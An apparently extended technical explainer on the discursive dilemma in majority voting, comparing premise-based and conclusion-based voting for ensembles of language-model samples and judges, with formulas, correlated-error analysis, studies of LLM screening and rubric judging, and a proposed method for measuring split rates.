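| 51, 20, 20, 9 | 12% | 34% | 44% | 42% | 33% | 22% |
| 55, 20, 20, 5 | 13% | 30% | 28% | 16% | 1% | <1% |

The figure in the first row is 25% because each premise has 50% support on average, which gives it an even chance of winning its vote, and both premises win a quarter of the time. The conclusion has only 25% support on average, so in a large group it almost always loses.

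In the other rows, the probability of a split tends to 0 or 1 as the group grows, because the share of members in each position gets closer to that position's probability. If α + β and α + γ are both above one half and α is below it, a large group will almost certainly split. If any of these inequalities is reversed, the probability of a split tends to 0. A change of one or two percentage points can therefore decide the long-run result, whether it moves α from 49% to 51% or moves the probabilities away from equal chances. With probabilities of 24%, 27%, 25% and 24%, for example, the second premise has only 49% support, so the probability of a split tends to 0.

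"Eventually" can mean a very large group, though. In that last case, the probability is still 17% with 1,501 members. In the bottom row of the table, it more than doubles between 3 and 11 members before it starts to fall. These systems often use between three and a few dozen samples, so the left-hand columns are more relevant to them than the limits.

*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* extends the analysis to any number of premises, any connection rule, and members with different probabilities, provided that their random variation is independent and that every position has at least some minimum chance. For rules that depend on two or more premises, the probability of a split either shrinks exponentially as the group grows or does not approach zero. For example, it shrinks exponentially if each member has a 64% or 70% chance of accepting both premises and is equally likely to hold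 any of the other three positions. The paper also proves that the probability does not approach zero when all positions are equally likely. List had observed only that it appeared to approach 25% in that case.

The probability of a split, averaged over every possible combination of α, β, γ and δ, rises from 5% with three members to 12.5% in very large groups. In very large groups, both premises win for a quarter of the combinations, and the conclusion loses in half of those because α is below one half.

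### How accuracy changes the probability

The premises of a factual question are true or false, so we can replace the four probabilities with a single measure of accuracy. Let *p* be the probability that a member judges a premise correctly, and suppose that being right about one premise has no bearing on being right about the other. For three members who are each 80% accurate, the formula gives:

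| Which premises are true | α | β | γ | Probability of a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 9.8% |
| Only the first | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 2.5% |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.6% |

Each false premise multiplies the probability of a split by (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is one quarter here. In the refund case, if each condition were independently true for half of all customers, three such samples would split on about 3.8% of complaints. Under an "or" rule the order reverses, so splits are most likely when both premises are false.

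When both premises are true, the formula becomes 6*p*⁴(1 − *p*)². The chance of a split is about 1.2% at 95% accuracy and peaks at 13.2% when accuracy is two thirds. Below that accuracy, splits become less likely because the group increasingly gets a premise wrong as well.

Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, used the same assumptions to calculate how often groups of 11 accept the conclusion under each voting method. Whenever conclusion-based voting accepts the conclusion, premise-based voting does too, so the difference between the two acceptance rates is the probability of a split. The table shows their results alongside those from the three-member formula.

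| Accuracy on each premise | 3 members, both true | 11 members, both true | 3 members, one true | 11 members, one true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.4% | 40.2% | 8.3% | 15.7% |
| 70% | 13.0% | 37.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 80% | 9.8% | 14.3% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% | <0.1% |
| 95% | 1.2% | <0.1% | 0.1% | <0.1% |

Adding members makes splits rarer when each member is 90% accurate. At 60% accuracy, adding members makes splits about three times as common if both premises are true, and almost twice as common if only one is.

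### The threshold for large groups

The same subtraction works for any number of premises. Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a majority says yes when each member says yes with probability *x*. With *k* true premises, a member accepts all of them with probability *pᵏ*, so:

probability of a split = *V*(*p*)ᵏ − *V*(*pᵏ*)

The first term is the probability that every premise wins, and the second is the probability that the conclusion wins. For three members, *V*(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³. With two premises and 80% accuracy, the formula gives 0.896² − 0.705, or 9.8%, as before.

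In a very large group, *V*(*x*) is close to 1 if *x* is above one half and close to 0 if it is below. A split is therefore nearly certain if the accuracy *p* is between one half and 2 to the power of −1/*k*, because *p* is then above one half but *pᵏ* is below it.

| Number of true premises | Splits become nearly certain if accuracy is between |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 and 0.707 |
| 5 | 0.5 and 0.871 |
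| 10 | 0.5 and 0.933 |

Members can split even when each is 90% accurate on every premise. With ten true premises, each member accepts all ten only 35% of the time. Three such members split 47% of the time, and a large group almost always does. With two true premises, three members of the same accuracy split 3.9% of the time, and a large group almost never does.

If accuracy varies between premises, splits persist in the long run only if the product of the accuracies is below one half. A member who is 95% accurate on one premise and 55% accurate on another gets both right 52% of the time, which is just enough to prevent splits in the long run. Splits also disappear if at least one premise is false and members are better than chance on every premise, because the majority then rejects the false premise.

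List considers it plausible that members are moderately accurate and concludes that splits may be quite likely. However, the probability that majority preferences go round in a circle, as with the tennis players, tends to 0 as the group grows if each voter is more likely to put the correct option first than any other option.

### Why more samples can make splits more common

Voting amplifies whatever most members tend to do, and they may tend to be right about each premise but wrong about the conclusion. In that case, adding members makes the vote more accurate on the premises and less accurate on the conclusion. If two premises are true and members judge each with 60% accuracy, on average 60% of members accept each premise but only 36% accept both. Going from 3 members to 11 then raises the probability that both premises win from 42% to 57%, and lowers the probability that the conclusion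 wins from 30% to 17%.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes a similar divergence when a model's most common answer is wrong but the right one sometimes appears. Taking more samples makes it more likely that at least one is right, but also that the vote picks the wrong answer. According to Althoubi, Bahuguna found that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, for one small model and on 65.7% for another. These results cover only the conclusions, so we can't tell how many of these problems involved a split without also knowing whether most samples had the premises right.

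The threshold applies to yes/no questions, where all wrong answers are the same. On numerical questions, wrong answers can differ, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Suppose samples read each of the two numbers in the delivery question correctly 60% of the time, so that 36% of them reach the right total. If the other 64% are spread over many different totals, the right one still wins and there is no split. It loses only if enough wrong readings lead to the same total, as happened when two pairs of samples both arrived at 40.

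### When a member's mistakes go together

So far we have assumed that a member that gets one premise wrong is no more likely to get the other wrong. In practice, one oversight could cause both errors. For example, a member that skips a paragraph of the customer's complaint may miss both the return date and the fact that the item was unused.

List points out that such dependence greatly reduces the probability of a split. A correlation *r* between a member's mistakes on two true premises changes the probabilities to:

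- α = *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)
- β = γ = (1 − *r*)*p*(1 − *p*)

For three members at 80% accuracy, a correlation of 0.5 between a member's errors on the two premises lowers the probability of a split from 9.8% to 2.8%. At a correlation of 1, every member is right about both premises or wrong about both, so splits are impossible. Negative correlation raises the probability, up to 14.4% at the lowest possible correlation (−0.25). Correlation can be negative if members tend to check one premise carefully and skim the other, because they then rarely get both wrong.

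Even a slight correlation can change the long-run result. At 70% accuracy, a correlation above about 0.05 raises α above one half, so large groups go from almost always splitting to almost never splitting. At 60% accuracy, the same change requires a correlation above 0.58.

One premise may also presuppose another. Alabert and Farré give the example of a court that asks whether a contract existed and whether the defendant breached it. A judge who thinks there was no contract cannot think that the defendant breached one, so every judge who accepts the breach accepts both premises. If a majority accepts the breach, the same majority therefore accepts the conclusion, and a split is impossible in a group of any size.

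This kind of dependence can make verdicts more accurate. With three members, 80% accuracy and two true premises, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance of a correct verdict from 70% to 81%, because fewer members vote wrongly when the same members make both mistakes. If both premises are false, the same correlation raises the chance of wrongly accepting the conclusion from 0.5% to 4%.

### When members make the same mistakes

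Mistakes can also coincide between members. This too tends to make splits rarer, but it doesn't improve the verdict. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often this happens among nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets and treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct.

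On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By the formula that Batra and colleagues applied to debates, the nine models therefore had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member (71.8%). Kohli estimated that nine independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent.

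Mixing models from different companies helped little, since their average correlation was 0.389, compared with about 0.436 for models from the same company. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the overall correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. On the other two datasets, the panel had 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes.

Kohli's models gave only a label, so the study doesn't measure splits. The correlations it reports don't determine how often splits occur either, because that depends on how members' mistakes coincide. Suppose nine members are each 80% accurate on each of two true premises, and mistakes on one premise are independent of mistakes on the other. The table compares four ways their mistakes might coincide.

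| How the nine members judge | Correlation between members | Effective votes | Split | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independently | 0 | 9 | 15.0% | 81.1% |
| In three blocs of three, identical within each bloc | 0.25 | 3 | 9.8% | 70.5% |
| All identically on 39% of questions, otherwise independently | 0.39 | 2.2 | 9.2% | 74.4% |
| In two blocs, of five and four | 0.44 | 2.0 | 0% | 64.0% |

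In the bottom row, the bloc of five wins every vote. Its members are consistent and agree with each other, so the group cannot split, but the group's verdict is only as accurate as a single member's. The third and fourth rows have similar numbers of effective votes but very different rates of splitting. Shared mistakes also reduce accuracy when one of the premises is false. Nine independent members would then reach the right verdict 99.3% of the time, compared with 84% for the two blocs.

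Shared mistakes can increase splits if they come from questions that are hard for everyone. Suppose each of 11 members is 95% accurate on half the questions and 65% accurate on the rest, again with both premises true. Alabert and Farré's figures imply a split on 21% of questions, compared with 14% if each member were 80% accurate on every question. This variation in difficulty also lowers verdict accuracy from 83% to 65%. In a group of three, the same variation lowers the probability of a split from 9.8% to 7.2%, so the effect on splits depends on group size. Kohli attributed only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall to difficulty, but judged difficulty by how much people disagreed. Models may find different items hard.

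Adding members does not necessarily correct a shared mistake. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a case in which every judge is better than chance, but there is a fixed probability that most of them lean towards the wrong label together. A method that assumes independence treats this agreement as strong evidence and keeps making errors however many judges are added. If members lean together like this on a premise, the majority judgment on it need not become reliable as the group grows, and List's limits of 0 and 1 need not hold.

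### Shared mistakes among samples of one model

Samples from one model share its preferences. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) attributes about 81–93% of the agreement among a model's wrong samples to those preferences on multiple-choice questions, and 59–78% on open-domain tasks.

Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes wrong samples agree more. The test compared answers from the same models, two sizes of Qwen3, with and without a long chain of reasoning. The full study drew 74,944 samples. For each problem with at least two wrong samples, Althoubi calculated the probability that two of them gave the same wrong answer.

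With reasoning switched on, this probability rose in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), by a median of 0.133. On GPQA-Diamond, it rose from 0.609 to 0.744 for the larger model. The models fail on different problems in the two modes, which could have distorted the comparison, so Althoubi repeated it using only problems with at least two errors in each mode. The probability still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

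Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Althoubi found that these effects roughly cancelled out, leaving the overall benefit of voting about the same. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models reasoned at length.

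The gain in accuracy should reduce splits in which the premises are true and most samples accept each of them, but the verdict is wrong. These splits occur only when fewer than half the samples reach the right answer, and reasoning makes such problems rarer. The effect of the increased agreement is harder to predict. Samples that agree on a wrong total may all have misread the same number, or they may have misread different numbers, as in the delivery example. A split can occur only if they misread different numbers, but Althoubi compared only final answers, which are the same in both cases.

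## What existing data show about frequency

None of the studies described so far reports how often an ensemble of language models splits, and there may not be a published rate yet. In 2021, before these systems existed, *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* called it unclear whether the paradox was a significant practical concern for groups of any kind.

Counting splits requires each member's ruling on every premise, each member's final answer, and the rule that connects the two. Most tests of voting record only the final answers. Tests in which language models grade a response against a list of criteria often record a ruling on each criterion and add up the points, but don't ask for an overall decision.

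### Screening research papers

The closest available records come from *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026). A systematic review tries to find all the research on a question, and reviewers start by reading titles and abstracts to discard papers that don't meet its criteria. In this study, nine models each screened all 34,528 papers from 24 software-engineering reviews. For each paper, every model judged whether it met each criterion and gave an overall decision to include or exclude it.

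The models received each review's rule as a formula, such as:

(IC1 AND IC2 AND IC3) AND NOT (EC1 OR EC2)

IC stands for an inclusion criterion, which a paper must meet, and EC for an exclusion criterion, which it must not meet. This is an "and" rule with five premises, because the three inclusion criteria must apply and the two exclusion criteria must not. The 24 reviews have 203 criteria in total, about eight each.

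Huotala and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of models with Gwet's AC1, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The average was 0.864 for overall decisions, 0.778 for inclusion criteria and 0.868 for exclusion criteria. Since the models included about 14% of papers, the overall average means that two models made the same decision on roughly nine papers in ten.

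Agreement varied far more between individual criteria. It was nearly perfect on whether a paper was in English, but only 0.065 on whether papers "do not mainly comprise software development-related MVPs" (minimum viable products, which are early versions of a product). Some of this disagreement is probably about what the criterion means. In a later test with eight newer models, spelling out the abbreviation and turning the criterion into a reason for exclusion raised agreement from 0.138 to 0.750. However, rewriting another criterion from the same review lowered agreement on it from 0.741 to 0.130.

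We cannot work out from these averages how often the nine models would split. Suppose a review has eight criteria, and four models find that a paper passes all of them. The other five each fail it on a different criterion. Every criterion then passes by at least eight votes to one, but the models vote five to four to exclude the paper. In this split, pairs of models agree on 86% of the rulings on criteria. If the five had all failed the paper on the same criterion, agreement would rise to 93% and the overall vote would still be five to four, but there would be no split, because a majority would also have failed the paper on that criterion.

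Huotala and colleagues do not count such cases. They also don't count how often a model's overall decision contradicts its own rulings, though they point out that this can happen, for instance if the model writes the decision first. They have released their scripts and data, and anyone with the models' raw responses could find the split rate as follows:

1. For each paper, take the majority ruling on each criterion and apply the review's formula to these rulings.
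2. Apply the formula to each model's own rulings, then take the majority of the nine results.
3. Take the majority of the nine overall decisions that the models actually gave.

The paper counts as a split if steps 1 and 3 give different results. Step 2 separates discursive dilemmas from the effects of inconsistent members, as in the refund cases. Nine models cannot tie unless some rulings are missing.

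The result would be informative because theory allows a wide range of frequencies. If nine models were each 90% accurate on each of eight criteria and made their mistakes independently, majority voting on each criterion and majority voting on the conclusion would give different results for about two-thirds of the papers that meet every criterion. If the models all made the same mistakes, the two methods would always agree.

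A single rate for the whole dataset could be misleading. One review supplies 28% of the papers, and the human reviewers excluded 88% of all papers, many presumably because they were plainly off topic. A discursive dilemma cannot occur when most models agree that a paper fails a particular criterion, so easy exclusions would lower the overall rate. Separate rates for each review, and for papers that meet all the criteria, would be more useful.

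### Computing the decision from the criteria

Huotala and colleagues also tested having models judge only the criteria while a program applies the formula. They ran eight newer models both ways on a sample of 1,726 papers.

| Average of eight models | Model gives the overall decision | Program computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant papers included | 41% | 38% |
| Included papers that are relevant | 64% | 62% |
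| Relevant papers missed | 212 | 222 |

The change made screening slightly stricter without making it more precise, and Huotala and colleagues advise against it. The result doesn't show how often the models had contradicted themselves, because the instructions and the output format changed at the same time, and contradictions in opposite directions could cancel out in the averages.

The experiment did not test premise-based voting either, because the program computed a separate decision for each model. Under the formula, one mistaken ruling on a criterion is enough for a model to exclude a relevant paper. If the models voted on each criterion first, the others could outvote one model's mistake.

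### How often models contradict their own rulings

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured such contradictions directly by asking language models to compare two responses on several criteria and then give a verdict. Under their rule, a response wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response is better on at least one criterion, the model must answer that the winner is undetermined.

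In one test, two models that reason before answering compared 700 pairs of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, seeing each pair in both orders. Qwen3-8B gave a verdict that broke the rule, based on its own rulings on those criteria, in 7 of 1,399 usable answers (0.5%). The larger Qwen3.8-27B never broke it in 1,399 answers. All seven of Qwen3-8B's errors were among the 196 answers in which it had reported a conflict between criteria, an error rate of 3.6% for those answers.

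Models that did not reason first did much worse. Pan and colleagues gave six of them the correct result on each of five criteria, so they only had to apply the rule. All six were right whenever one response was clearly better or the two were equal. But on 1,345 pairs with conflicting criteria, they wrongly named a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. In a similar test with reasoning switched on, three models made 2 such errors in 9,720 judgments.

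Inconsistent members may therefore be rare among recent reasoning models, at least when the prompt states a simple rule and the model writes its rulings next to its verdict. Other studies found higher rates of flawed reasoning behind right answers, but this doesn't conflict, since they counted many kinds of flaw in much longer solutions.

A split can occur only if the members share an explicit rule for weighing the criteria. When Pan and colleagues left the weighing open, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts, nearly always the response that was ahead on more criteria. This reflects a majority of criteria within one model, not a majority of members.

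### Replacing a person's scores with other people's

Pan and colleagues also report a much larger number that could easily be mistaken for a split rate. It comes from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of responses on the same three criteria and chose an overall winner. They applied their rule to one person's scores and checked whether the result matched that person's overall choice. They then repeated the check using the average of the other three people's scores.

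In 2,707 comparisons for which both versions of the rule gave a winner, that winner differed from the person's choice 16 times (0.6%) when the rule used that person's own scores and 780 times (28.8%) when it used the other people's averages.

The first figure shows that people were almost always consistent when the rule picked a winner. The second shows that they often disagreed with one another about the criteria. The MultiPref test compares one person's verdict with premises from everyone else. A test for splits also compares a verdict with other people's premises, but the verdict is that of the whole group.

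Suppose three people prefer response A on every criterion and overall, while a fourth prefers response B on every criterion and overall. This comparison would count as an error for the fourth person, because the other three people's scores contradict that person's choice. But the group prefers A by three votes to one on every criterion and overall, so there is no split.

The increase does not depend on combining scores, because disagreement between two people is enough to produce it. When Pan and colleagues replaced each person's scores with those of one other person, the error rate on 2,175 comparisons rose from 0.6% to 29.9%. With averages, the error rate on the same comparisons was 27.1%.

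The same dataset could be used to calculate a split rate for people, since it contains 10,461 comparisons with scores and overall choices from all four raters. However, four raters can tie, and they don't share a rule for resolving conflicts between criteria. In 23 comparisons, all four raters agreed on which response was better on each criterion, but different responses won on different criteria. The raters still disagreed about the overall winner in seven of those comparisons.

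### How often members disagree about premises

Discursive dilemmas need disagreement about at least two premises, so their frequency depends partly on how common such disagreement is. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether reports by three AI research tools met each of 931 criteria. The models agreed on 78.5% of these decisions. Each report had about 14 criteria, so they disagreed on around three per report on average.

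The two graders disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis, but only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or depth of coverage. They still ranked the three tools in the same order. Graders can therefore disagree often about premises without changing the overall result, although the result here was a ranking by average score, not a yes-or-no verdict.

Stronger models also disagree on narrow questions. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), three models (GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) voted on whether an answer about a document stated a particular fact. Depending on which model was left out, the other two reached the panel's verdict on 78% to 89% of these claims, so the three were not unanimous on at least a fifth of them. Each question came with about 45 claims, so nearly every answer must have included several disputed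 ones. The benchmark reports the share of claims that an answer gets right and has no rule for combining the claims into a single verdict.

Models often make the same mistake, so their agreement on a premise doesn't show that it is correct. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. Shared mistakes like these would make premises look less contested.

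None of these disagreement rates gives a split rate, because they don't show whether the same members dispute several premises.

### Courts and experiments

The best-documented human cases come from the US Supreme Court. *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy* defines them as decisions in which a majority of the justices support the judgment, but each possible rationale for it is rejected by a majority, as in the original refund case.

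Legal scholars have found about twenty voting paradoxes in the court's decisions. One count also lists eleven cases before 2010 in which the court accepted that a precedent was good law and applied to the case, but did not uphold it. The court has decided many thousands of cases, so these counts suggest a rate well under 1%.

The true rate could be higher, because justices vote on the outcome, and their views on each issue are known only if they write about them or join an opinion that does. A justice who strikes down a law on one ground may never address the other, in which case nobody can tell how the court would have voted on it. The justices also read one another's drafts and can change their positions before the decision, unlike independent samples from a language model.

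Psychology experiments on the paradox don't measure how often groups produce it on their own. In one, participants saw a set of judgments about whether someone was both young and trilingual, in which a majority accepted each description but a majority rejected the combination. The researchers built the paradox into the materials because they wanted to know which voting method people would choose in such a case.

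### How to measure the split rate

An experiment on language models could avoid the gaps in the court records by collecting every ruling. It would have four parts.

The prompt should list the premises and state the rule that connects them. Each premise should contain only one condition, because combining conditions can hide where the models disagree. In Huotala and colleagues' study, one exclusion criterion covered papers that described prototypes without discussing methods, papers not written in English, and several other kinds. Agreement on it was 0.475. When the researchers made language a separate criterion, the models agreed perfectly on it, but agreement on the rest was still only 0.416.

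The material should also contain enough information to judge every premise. Models often disagreed about criteria such as the year of publication, which an abstract rarely mentions. An option like Autorubric's "cannot assess" would stop members from guessing, but the researchers would have to decide beforehand how to count it.

Researchers can ask each member a separate question about each premise and about the answer. If a member answers all the questions in one response, it may adjust some answers to fit the others. Using a separate prompt for each question makes this less likely, but if the members are repeated samples from one model, the answers can't be grouped by member.

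Suppose both conditions for a refund are met, but 40% of samples skip the relevant paragraph and reject both. If each response judges both conditions together, the other 60% accept both and grant the refund, so in the long run there is no split between the majority votes on the conditions and on the refund. If each condition has its own prompt, 60% of samples still accept each one. But if the researchers paired these answers at random, only 36% of the pairs would contain two acceptances, and they would wrongly conclude that most members had grounds to refuse.

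For repeated samples, the main measurement should collect the premises and the answer in a single response, with the premises first. Separate prompts work better for a panel of different models, where each model can count as one member throughout. A third run should prompt only for the final answer, as in an ordinary voting system. If its verdicts differ from the main run's, the extra questions have changed the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure.

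A program should apply the rule to each member's rulings and compare the result with that member's answer. The three steps described for the screening data then give separate counts of discursive dilemmas and of conflicts caused by inconsistent members.

**Report rates for all items and for contested items.** Suppose an ensemble decides 1,000 refund complaints and produces ten discursive dilemmas.

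| Complaints | Number | Discursive dilemmas | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Members disagree about at least one condition | 300 | 10 | 3.3% |
| Members disagree about both conditions | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The first rate is useful to an operator who wants to know how often the problem will arise. It depends heavily on how many easy complaints the shop receives, so it may not apply to another shop. The last rate is more useful for comparing systems because it excludes complaints where a dilemma was impossible. It still depends on the number of members and how they divide, so researchers should report it separately for each group size.

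The experiment would need to be fairly large. If researchers found ten cases in 1,000 items, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 1.8%, and if they found none, it could still be 0.3%. The uncertainty is greater if the items come from a few sources that each have their own rules, as in the 24 reviews, because one badly worded criterion can affect hundreds of items.

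## Which result is more often right when the two conflict

When the two voting methods disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz asked which one is more likely to be right. In their example, a university department votes on whether to give a candidate tenure, which requires both good teaching and good research. The department might care only about making the right decision, or it might also want to make it for the right reasons, which means judging both premises, teaching and research, correctly. If the candidate teaches well but does poor research, and the department says no because it believes the candidate teaches poorly but does good research, the decision is right but the reasons are wrong.

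*Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006) concludes that premise-based voting is always better than conclusion-based voting at reaching the right answer for the right reasons, and usually better when only the answer matters.

### Why the facts decide which method wins

In the refund case with three members, A accepts both conditions, B thinks the item was used, and C thinks it came back late. Premise-based voting results in a refund, and conclusion-based voting does not.

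If the customer did return the item in time and unused, the refund is correct, and only premise-based voting grants it. List shows that when both premises are true, premise-based voting always does at least as well as conclusion-based voting, because any majority for the refund is also a majority for each condition.

Now suppose the customer had used the item, but the members vote exactly as before. Refusing the refund is now correct, and only conclusion-based voting produces that result. When at least one premise is false, conclusion-based voting gives the correct answer whenever premise-based voting does, judging the answer alone and not the reasons for it. Premise-based voting produces a refusal only if the members vote down some premise, and everyone who rejects that premise also votes against the refund, so conclusion-based voting produces a refusal too.

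The correct refusal depends on luck, though. C wrongly classifies the item as returned late and unused, and those two mistakes lead it to vote for refusal. Without C's vote, refusal would have no majority.

A different set of votes shows what the right reasons require. The item again came back in time but used.

| | Returned in time? | Unused? | Refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | yes | no | no |
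| A | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| C | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

Both methods refuse the refund, so they don't conflict here. Premise-based voting refuses it for the right reasons, because the majority is right about each condition. Conclusion-based voting would do so only if a majority of members were each right about both conditions, and only A is. Whenever such a majority exists, the vote on each condition is also right, so premise-based voting always does at least as well by this standard. With three independent members who are each 80% accurate on each condition, Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas give premise-based voting an 80% chance of reaching the right result for the right reasons, compared with 70% for conclusion-based voting.

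As the group grows, the first figure approaches 100% for any accuracy above one half, while the second approaches zero unless accuracy exceeds the 70.7% threshold for two premises. Under an "or" rule, the results for the bare answer reverse, so premise-based voting does at least as well as conclusion-based voting when both premises are false, and conclusion-based voting does at least as well when at least one is true.

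### Which answer to trust in a split

In a group of three, a split always means that each premise won by two votes to one. If the members are equally accurate and independent, one vote for and one against cancel out, which leaves the evidence of a single vote in favor. If each premise was as likely to be true as false before the vote, it is true with probability *p*, the accuracy of one member, after it. The premise-based answer is right when both premises are true, which has probability *p*².

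Larger groups can produce wider majorities, which are stronger evidence. The table gives the share of conflicts in which the premise-based answer is right, assuming each premise is true half the time.

| Accuracy on each premise | 3 members | 11 members |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 52% |
| 70% | 49% | 76% |
| 80% | 64% | 90% |
| 90% | 81% | 97% |

Conclusion-based voting is more often right only in the first two rows for three members. This agrees with Bovens and Rabinowicz, who found that it does better when the group is small, its members are not very accurate, and both premises are seldom true together. If each premise is true only a quarter of the time and members are 80% accurate, the premise-based answer is right in 33% of conflicts with three members and 75% with 11.

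Across all questions, the choice of method makes little difference, because the two methods agree on most of them. If each premise is true half the time, three members with 80% accuracy reach the right answer 90.1% of the time by voting on premises and 89.1% by voting on the conclusion. At 60% accuracy, the figures are 71.0% and 73.4%.

The same reasoning applies to the pay-rise case, where all three employees vote against the sacrifice even though each premise wins a two-to-one majority. If the employees are 80% accurate and each premise had an even chance of being true beforehand, all three premises are true with probability 0.8³, or 51%, so the unanimous vote would be wrong slightly more often than right. This assumes that each employee's judgments on the three premises are independent.

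Alabert and Farré prove that premise-based voting is better for every group size and every accuracy above one half, if the rates of wrongly accepting a false conclusion and wrongly rejecting a true one count equally. Their result differs from the table because this weighting treats true and false conclusions as equally common. In the table, the conclusion is true only a quarter of the time, so avoiding wrong acceptances matters more.

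The two mistakes may also have different costs. In a three-member split at 80% accuracy, the refund is due 64% of the time, but a shop should still refuse it if granting an undeserved refund costs more than about 1.8 times as much as refusing a deserved one. Alabert and Farré show that when the two mistakes are weighted unequally, the best choice can be either method or a compromise they call the path-by-path rule. Under this rule, the group accepts the conclusion if the members who accept both premises outnumber those who reject the first, and also outnumber those who reject the second.

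Suppose three of seven members accept both refund conditions, two reject only the first and two reject only the second. Conclusion-based voting denies the refund by four votes to three, but the path-by-path rule grants it because the three who accept both conditions outnumber each group of two. In groups of three or five, the two rules always give the same result.

### Voting on a million steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether voting on small pieces of a problem works in practice with language models. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the researchers allowed no mistakes.

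They gave each move to a separate set of calls to gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling responses until one led every other by *k* votes, then started the next step from the winning position. It also discarded responses that were very long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong. With *k* = 3, it solved the puzzle without error.

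The mathematics explains why a small lead is enough. Suppose each response is right with probability *p*, and all wrong responses agree, which is the hardest case for the vote. The chance that the right move wins is then:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If each response is 99% accurate, taking one response per move would probably fail within the first few hundred moves. If the winning answer must lead by three votes, the vote picks a wrong move about once in 970,000 steps, and the whole puzzle is solved 34% of the time. With a required lead of four, the vote is wrong about once in 96 million steps, and the puzzle is solved 98.9% of the time. Raising the required lead by one vote allows a task about 99 times as long at the same reliability, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*. The total number of responses grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*, so a billion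 steps would take about 1,500 times as many responses as a million.

Voting on more moves at once is far more expensive. Two responses of *m* moves agree only if every move matches, which becomes rare as *m* grows. In Meyerson and colleagues' model, the cost rises roughly in proportion to 1/*p*ᵐ⁻¹, where *p* is the accuracy per move. At 99% accuracy, voting on blocks of 100 moves multiplies the cost by about 2.7, and blocks of 1,000 by about 23,000. Voting on complete solutions, the closest equivalent of conclusion-based voting, would be impractical.

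This favours voting on small parts, but the task suits that method unusually well. A sequence of moves is right only if every move is right, so mistakes cannot cancel out as C's did. The agents also start each step from the position the previous vote settled, whereas the members in the refund case judge all the premises separately. Meyerson and colleagues therefore did not test which answer is right when the two methods disagree.

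Their success also depended on mistakes rarely coinciding. When they ran the model twice on the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. A few steps in the full puzzle were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. They warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate could ruin a long task.

### When most samples make the same mistake

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a puzzle where this happens. In Checkers Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and the two colours must swap places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, so 17 checkers of each colour need only 323. As before, the prompt gave the models the strategy.

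Most steps were easy, but on a few, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. They mainly had trouble copying long rows of identical checkers. For example, o4-mini would leave out a red checker when another joined a long red row.

Voting makes a step less accurate when one wrong response is more likely than the right one. If the right response has a 40% chance and one wrong response has the other 60%, the right one wins only 23% of the time when winning requires a three-vote lead, and less than 2% of the time when it requires a ten-vote lead. When the wrong response wins, all later steps start from a wrong position.

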